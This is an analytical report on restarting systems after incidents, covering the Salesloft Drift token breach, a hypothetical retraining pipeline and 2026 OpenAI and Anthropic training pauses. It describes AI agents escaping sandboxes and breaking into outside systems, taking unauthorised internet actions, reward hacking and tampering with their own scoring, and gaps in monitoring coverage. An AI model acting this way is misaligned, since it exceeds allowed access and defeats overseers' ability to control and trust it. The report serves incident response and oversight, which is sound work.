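The Salesloft Drift incident shows what can happen when a company reconnects a system before it understands what went wrong. Drift is a chatbot for business websites made by Salesloft, a sales-software company that has since combined with Clari. The attackers used Drift's connections to other software and, according to the companies, didn't need to manipulate the chatbot's answers.

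Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives Mandiant's findings. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and later entered Drift's cloud environment, which held OAuth tokens. These let one service use another on a customer's behalf.

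*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the intruder targeted hundreds of accounts.

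On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft asked customers' administrators to reconnect straight away and told customers who didn't link Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

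Mandiant later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. If those dates are right, customers who reconnected promptly in August gave Drift new tokens while the intrusion was still under way. The companies don't mention any misuse of those tokens in their statements, but a new token offers little protection if the intruder can still reach where it is stored.

Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other software with their own API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) had to revoke those keys themselves in the other software. When a vendor announces that it has replaced "all" credentials, customers should check which ones the vendor controls.

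The companies restored the connections separately:

| Connection or service | Switched off | Restored | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift to Salesforce | Tokens revoked 20 August, link disabled 28 August | No restoration in Salesforce's public notice | None |
| Other Salesloft products to Salesforce | 28 August | 7 September | Salesloft's security measures, which Mandiant validated |
| Drift to Google Workspace | 28 August | Google gave no date | None |
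| Drift's chat and reporting | 5 September | 16 September | New credentials, better logging, narrower privileges |
| Drift's other integrations | 5 September | Gradually, from mid-September | No separate grounds |

Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) shows that Salesforce disabled Drift at 04:09 UTC on 28 August and cut off Salesloft's other products later that day. The second step was a precaution, as Salesloft had no evidence that those products were compromised. They were reconnected ten days later, after Mandiant found that the incident was contained and that Drift's systems were technically separate from Salesloft's. Mandiant had found only some reconnaissance in the Salesloft application environment. These findings were a reasonable basis for treating Drift and Salesloft differently, provided the separation was as good as Mandiant believed.

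Restoring the link didn't immediately restart the exchange of data. While the connection was off, Salesloft had kept using the last data it received, and records on both sides had changed. According to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), its staff worked with each customer to reconcile the data before re-enabling synchronisation. The support assistant's company should do the same before it restores write access to customer records. If an employee changed a delivery address by hand during the pause, an old queued update could change it back.

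Salesloft's testing was less well isolated. Before Drift returned, the company warned customers that systems it was turning on over a weekend for security testing might send them automated Drift notifications, and asked them to disregard these. Customers who did so might also have ignored a genuine warning or a message from the intruder. Isolated tests avoid this problem because they cannot contact customers.

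Drift's return on 16 September didn't reconnect it to Salesforce, because each company controlled its own end of the link. In March 2026, Clari + Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift in favour of a partner's product. It cited product strategy and didn't mention the breach. Salesforce marked its notice resolved on 17 June 2026 without reporting that Drift had been reconnected.

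A "resolved" notice therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a connection has been restored, so customers need to check the connection itself. In another example, Salesforce disabled the connection to an app called Klue Battlecards in June 2026 after detecting unusual activity. Its *Security Advisory* (2026) is now marked "Resolved" but has no update about restoring the app.

### Reconnecting to a model provider

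Reconnection is harder when the compromised part is a model the company rents from a provider over the internet. The company can't inspect the model's weights, training data or servers, so it has to judge the provider by the model's behaviour and what the provider is willing to document.

OWASP advises replacing the access keys and limiting use of the provider until the customer trusts its security again. It also recommends rechecking everything the model produced during the compromised period, either with another provider's model or with the customer's own checks. For the support assistant, ten affected days would mean 20,000 conversations, which would take 333 hours to read at a minute each. Staff should begin with outputs that still have an effect, such as promised refunds, changes to customer records and notes in agent memory. All 20,000 conversations should stay out of training until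 staff have checked them.

A second model can then compare the remaining answers with the company's written rules. If it flags 5% of the 20,000, staff have 1,000 to read, which takes about 17 hours. They should also read a random sample of the other 19,000, because the second model will miss some errors. If they read 300 and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, which could still leave up to about 190 wrong answers. The check also sends customers' conversations to another company, so the legal staff need to approve it first.

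OWASP next suggests testing the provider's model with sandboxed requests and simulated attacks. The support assistant's staff could connect dummy tools, send invented questions that contain no customer data, and compare the answers with ones saved before the incident. They should ask each question several times because answers vary. Repeating the same set every day afterwards is useful because, as OWASP notes, a change in the answers to fixed inputs may indicate an update by the provider, poisoned data or unauthorised fine-tuning. The test results don't distinguish between these causes, so the company has to ask the provider.

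OWASP also tells customers to request a root-cause analysis and, in its advice on supply-chain attacks, a written closure statement summarising the repair and remaining risk. A useful statement would list the affected model versions and dates, what the provider still doesn't know, and who checked the repair. A statement that the provider has "found no evidence of ongoing activity" is weaker. Salesloft wrote something similar in August 2025, and Mandiant later dated the intrusion to 5 September. Salesloft may have been reporting exactly what it knew. An outside investigator's findings are stronger evidence, even though the provider usually pays for them.

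The provider then needs new approval, since the old approval predates what the company has learned. OWASP recommends including the findings from the incident in the new security review. The company might keep the provider but send it less personal data, or have a second provider ready. After approval, the provider's model should go through the same stages as the company's own repaired models. If the provider can change the model without notice, the approval may soon cover a version that is no longer in use. The daily test questions reduce this risk but won't catch every change.

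### Restarting automated retraining

Since the pause began, the support assistant's new conversations and ratings have been going into quarantine. Staff should leave every answer written by the suspect adapters out of the first training run, including any that Thursday's adapter gave after the pause, because these answers may contain faults that a reader wouldn't see. Refund answers written by employees and answers from the restored version can go on to screening.

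Screening should check for patterns as well as wrong facts. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples, so a group of 50 nearly identical conversations deserves attention even if each looks harmless. Limiting each customer's contribution also helps. If each account can supply at most five conversations to a run, an attacker needs at least ten accounts to supply 50. The first run can also be small enough for one person to read in full. At one minute each, 500 conversations take a little over eight hours.

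An engineer starts the first runs by hand, from the base model or an approved adapter. CoSAI recommends testing the result for robustness and bias and checking it against performance and fairness thresholds before it goes fully live. Staff should compare each new adapter with both the restored Monday adapter and the previous night's. After the new adapter has answered copied requests and served a small share of customers, a named person decides whether to promote it.

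The automatic promotion script can run during this period without permission to change the version in use. It records whether it would have promoted each adapter, and staff compare that with the reviewer's decision. If the script would have promoted an adapter that the reviewer rejected, staff need to fix the script's tests before relying on it again.

The monitors need a new baseline for acceptable behaviour before automatic promotion returns, and OWASP recommends setting one after an incident. For the support assistant, staff should calculate it only from days when the repaired version was in use.

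Automatic promotion can return after a stated number of clean cycles. A cycle is clean if the data passed screening, the adapter passed its tests, the script and the person agreed, and the adapter caused no serious fault in use. The support assistant's company might require 14 clean cycles, which is a judgement rather than an established standard. Fourteen cycles cover two full weeks of customer behaviour if the job runs nightly, and longer if staff need several days for each promotion.

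Fourteen clean cycles provide only modest statistical evidence. If one cycle in five had a fault that staff would notice, 14 clean ones in a row would still happen about 4% of the time. If one in 20 did, a run that long would happen almost half the time. Ruling out a fault rate of one in 20 or higher with 95% confidence would take 59 clean cycles in a row. A company whose model can spend money or change medical records might reasonably wait that long, or never return to automatic promotion.

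Once the script is allowed to promote adapters again, a failed test or an unexplained alert should stop promotion until a person has looked into it. The pipeline should also keep more than four old adapters, since 30 of them, at 200 megabytes each, take up only six gigabytes.

The company should also consider whether it needs to promote a new adapter every night. New refund rules reach the assistant through the index, so a week-old adapter may answer almost as well as last night's. Promoting one adapter a week manually would give staff time to examine each one.

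## How OpenAI and Anthropic paused and restarted work after incidents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of the training, testing or internal use of their own models, then had to decide when to restart. Unlike the invented support assistant, these cases can show how a company behaves when a pause delays its most valuable work. Both companies worried mainly about harmful actions during a run, so they put more effort into closing off networks and monitoring the models than into looking for poisoned data.

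Nearly all the details in this table come from the companies' own accounts.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Safeguards added | Condition for restarting | Who judged it met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, disclosed 20 July | Unwanted actions during internal use | Employees' access | Testing and training of the model | Monitoring of whole sessions, new tests | Satisfactory tests of the safeguards | OpenAI | Limited access returned |
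| OpenAI's Astra, from 7 August | Possible critical cyber capability | Work below the new security standard | Work that met it | Isolation, restricted networks and tools, monitoring of all agents | Each activity meets the standard | OpenAI | Some work resumed; many workloads still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, two weeks | Hugging Face incident, Astra's capability | Training of the latest models meant for release | Other research, product work | Isolation, network controls, wider monitoring | Hardened environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI | Smaller-scale training resumed |
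| OpenAI's largest planned run, until 28 August | Same | That run | Smaller runs and tests | Stricter rules for the training environment | Evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards | OpenAI | Restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI's frontier models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use | Break-out tests by AI agents | Offline environments, software fixes, better shutdown systems | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | Restarted 1 October |
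| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, from July | Break-ins during evaluations | External tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Review of earlier transcripts | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, rules for partners | New measures in place | Anthropic | Both resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic's training environments, several weeks | Same | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk environments | Real-time blocking | New classifier or, for some, manual review | Anthropic | Most resumed; some still paused on 31 August |

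In every row, the company that wanted to resume the work also decided when the work could resume. Outsiders have to judge those decisions by how precise the conditions for resuming were and what evidence the company published.

### Restoring the long-horizon model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains this repair more fully than OpenAI explained its later ones. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes acted outside the limits employees had set, which OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve.

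OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer, gave users a better view of long sessions and added a monitor that follows an entire session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To check the repair, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI classed the ones they missed as low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

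Replaying the original failures is the right kind of test, and many companies would skip it. But OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how high the failure rate might still be. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The timeout prevented any harm, but a restart decision should probably be based on what the model tried to do.

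OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access returned. It was also adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often, which is reasonable if most interruptions are false alarms. But each adjustment changes the tested system, so OpenAI would need to repeat the replay.

### OpenAI's August pauses

Fortune (2026) reports that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Separately, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack.

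The Astra pause was therefore a precaution based on what the model could do, not a response to an incident. Fortune reports that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at this level while it worked out further protections. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls, and each activity could resume once it met them. This rule is usable because staff can apply it to one workload at a time without waiting for the whole programme.

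OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered the latest models it intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. In one run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and some received rewards after using unintended methods. Stopping training made sense because, although cutting off the internet limits the damage such a model can do, continued training can still make the next checkpoint more inclined to behave this way.

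OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend.

The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks were over. On 18 August OpenAI said it wanted to use smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and establish more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the restart was based on new safety and security requirements that OpenAI had put in place for the training environment.

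These two statements don't quite match, because a company can put requirements in place and still fail to find evidence of alignment. OpenAI may well have had both by 28 August. But it didn't publish a threshold for the alignment evidence beforehand or link a particular result to the restart afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether the run met the 18 August condition.

*Path to Astra* contains evidence about Astra itself. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with decoy targets that they could attack instead of doing the work. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried to reach them. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions.

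That is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence about the restarted run than it seems. The large runs that OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra. The current model's good behaviour is only the starting point for the run, and weeks of reinforcement learning can change it. A perfect score also means little without knowing how many tests were run. OpenAI had written in July that test conditions never perfectly match actual use.

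OpenAI brought work back in a fairly cautious order, first continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls and holding the larger runs longer. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, which suggests that size was not its only criterion for choosing what to restart.

OpenAI's explanations for these changes differ somewhat. According to Fortune, it told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. These statements can both be true if OpenAI acted when it did because of the incident but chose the safeguards as part of a broader plan.

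Although the safeguards came from a broader plan, they were closely related to what went wrong. Stronger isolation and wider monitoring are relevant to agents that left a test environment, and OpenAI was also changing how it rewarded models so that they gained less from exploiting flaws in their tasks. The remark to reporters is therefore weak evidence that the pause failed to address the cause. A bigger problem, which Fortune pointed out at the time, was that OpenAI hadn't yet published a full technical account of the hack, so it was hard to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

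### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a wider pause. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This condition is weak because it depends on how confident the people who want to restart feel.

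OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains the decision. It describes offline training environments and a large red-teaming exercise, in which OpenAI attacked its own defences to find their weaknesses. This detailed explanation came 22 days after the restart, so people outside the company could not question it beforehand.

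OpenAI used its strongest models as the attackers in the test. Internal use of frontier models was paused at the time, so running them must have required an exception. The exception was defensible because a weaker attacker would have given false assurance that stronger models could be contained. But the test carried the risk that the pause was meant to remove, so it needed its own containment.

During the exercise, the agents discovered unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some of these let the agents leave their sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

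OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. An agent might still be able to get out with more effort, or get out and be seen. A claim with stated limits is more useful than an assurance that the environment is secure, but it means the restart depends on people responding quickly to whatever the monitors catch.

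The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, and that corrected versions have since been released. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it had discovered in its review since July.

OpenAI has continued to revise its controls since the restart. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with sandboxes as the main protection during research.

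### Anthropic's pauses and manual reviews

Anthropic's pauses followed the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July, which happened during misconfigured evaluations. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains what the company changed before restarting work.

The break-ins had happened in a third party's test environment, so Anthropic wrote rules for outside evaluators as well as for itself. Evaluators should normally keep the environment off the internet, check its configuration before each evaluation and run a monitor that can end the exercise. They should also confirm that every task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. Anthropic asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced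 cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. External evaluations then resumed, but the post doesn't explain who checks that a partner follows the rules.

For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. It also searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to outside resources, though models had used several configuration mistakes. By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted its internal evaluations but was still working on those mistakes, so it evidently didn't require every known fault to be fixed first. It relied on several layers of defence so that one mistake would no longer be enough to cause a break-in.

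Anthropic set more specific conditions for training, which varied by environment. A training environment is a task together with its tools and scoring method. Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks and built a similar classifier for them. It modified the classifier so as not to reward models for evading it, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it might learn to hide its behavior. Most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold until a person reviewed them, and others until a better classifier was ready.

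Manual review is a sensible condition for restarting, and Anthropic had already tried it on a large scale. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to conceal its real reasoning. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the software and the review process. It flagged problems in over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they had been repaired and given new certificates.

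Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. A restart condition that required only human review would have passed those environments. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

Anthropic also had an earlier success with a rollback. In February it noticed that a model in training was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers because a reward for honesty favoured them. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments, which would otherwise probably have taught the model the same behaviour again. It had a good checkpoint to return to because it caught the problem early.

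To see how much flawed training environments matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several public Claude models.

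This is fairly good evidence that what a model practises in training can cause the behaviour seen in the summer's incidents, and so that reviewing environments is worth the delay. But the experiment used a far larger share of flawed environments than a normal run, which mixes a few into many sound ones, and it doesn't establish how many are enough to cause the behaviour. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents.

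### The dispute over self-judged restarts

No outside body is known to have approved any of these restarts. Outsiders did review other parts of the work, but those reviews were not approvals to restart. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, wrote a joint report on the Hugging Face incident. Fortune covered it together with OpenAI's own report, and both reports concern what happened in July.

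METR and Redwood also each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They could read the company's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They studied the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July and didn't evaluate the changes OpenAI was making at the time, which its restarts relied on.

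METR's findings show that insiders can miss flaws in their own monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. METR also found several weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told METR that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR hadn't verified this.

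The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they expected more openness in future.

As of 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work and was planning an independent review by METR. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* noted that OpenAI had already published an outside review of its incident.

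The companies have reasonable arguments for making these decisions themselves. Their engineers know the systems best, and an outsider would need weeks to learn them. According to The Straits Times, AI companies also fear that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to competitors. Both companies' behavior suggests they wanted more than good publicity. They kept some work on hold after they could have declared the pause over, and they disclosed failures that reflect badly on them, such as the dismissed warnings at Anthropic.

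The counterargument is that even honest laboratories have an incentive to restart too early. Every day of a pause loses a laboratory money and perhaps its lead over competitors, while much of the harm from restarting too early would fall on other people, as Hugging Face discovered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but rolled this back in February. A company that can rewrite its commitments can drop them when keeping them would hurt its business. Anthropic now says that the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

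The support assistant's company handles this problem by having an engineer from another team review the restart. OpenAI and Anthropic may well do something similar internally. But when other organisations are also at risk, a reviewer from the same company shares the conflict of interest. The case for outside review is strongest for the largest restarts and rather weak for a single training environment that an engineer has repaired.

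### What the September incident shows about the August restart

The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, but the timing doesn't establish that the restart was a mistake. The Straits Times and The Tribune describe the model only as a research model, and it may have had nothing to do with the restarted run. Even if it did, the decision to restart could still have been a careful one.

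How strongly this incident suggests that OpenAI was careless depends on how often careful and careless restarts lead to such incidents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of careful restarts and 40% of careless ones lead to an incident like this within 23 days. Someone who had thought both kinds of restart equally likely should now put the chance that OpenAI was careless at 80%. With rates of 20% and 30%, the chance would be only 60%. The comparison is harder still because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in August, so in September it may have caught something that it would previously have missed.

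On 18 August, OpenAI described network restrictions under which one compromised workload or service shouldn't by itself open a path to the internet. A month later, a model got limited internet access through a configuration error. The incident counts against the restrictions, but OpenAI had only started to implement them in August and reserved the strictest ones for Astra and cyber work, so they may not yet have covered that environment. If they did, they didn't work as intended.

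The results of the later red-teaming are better evidence than the timing. OpenAI had also attacked its own research environments before the August restarts, but that exercise either missed the weaknesses that its agents found after 20 September or didn't cover the right places. Some of these weaknesses may have been new, but the one in Brotli already existed in August. The tool's developers had fixed its cause in their source code in February without releasing a new version, so anyone using the released version in August had the flaw, although nobody then knew it was a security problem.

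On this evidence, OpenAI should have tested more thoroughly before 28 August, given the importance of the run. Judging whether its decision was unreasonable, given what it knew that day, would require the internal record of the decision. OpenAI deserves credit for pausing quickly in September, when it stopped far more than the one run even though the affected model's access was limited.

### Written safety arguments before training

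In September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on systems that it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. It also described a mandatory alignment test before Astra could be used more widely inside the company. A related proposal that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require a written safety argument before frontier training continues.

Safety cases come from engineering, and safety-critical industries have long used them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes training, and argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

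A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support or contradict. For the restart of a large training run, the main claim might be that the run can continue without serious harm to anyone outside the company. It could rest on these:

- **The model can't reach outside systems.** The evidence would be a check of the actual network settings and the results of break-out attempts by strong models.
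- **Staff would notice an escape and stop it in time.** The evidence would be alerts that somebody set off on purpose and a timed shutdown.
- **The run doesn't reward the behaviour behind the last incident.** The evidence would be a review of the tasks and tests of early checkpoints.

The company would also state the argument's assumptions and what would make it withdraw the argument. If OpenAI had published something like this on 28 August, the September incident would have contradicted a specific claim, perhaps one about network settings. Readers could then have seen whether the repair addressed that claim and which other runs relied on it.

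One objection to safety cases is that people write them to reach a conclusion they already favour. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire in flight in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. He found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A laboratory that expects to restart next week could easily make the same assumption about its own system. Assigning someone to argue against the restart would help, as would having someone outside the company read the safety case.

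An aircraft stays much the same after approval, but a training run changes the model. Anthropic's model picked up its bad habits within the three days of training that the company later discarded, so an argument approved at the start of a months-long run could soon no longer apply. The approval would have to cover a short stretch of training and lapse unless new tests supported it.

Some critics will also doubt that anyone can gather enough evidence, because tests that find no problems show little about rare behaviour. A written argument can make this gap in the evidence visible, though it doesn't close it. It also lets a company continue by relying on containment when the evidence of alignment is poor, provided the company admits it is doing so.

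Review also takes time. METR and Redwood spent three weeks on the monitoring system alone, nearly twice as long as the whole September pause. Checking a short argument against a sample of its evidence should be much faster, particularly if the company writes most of the argument before an incident and the reviewers already know the systems.
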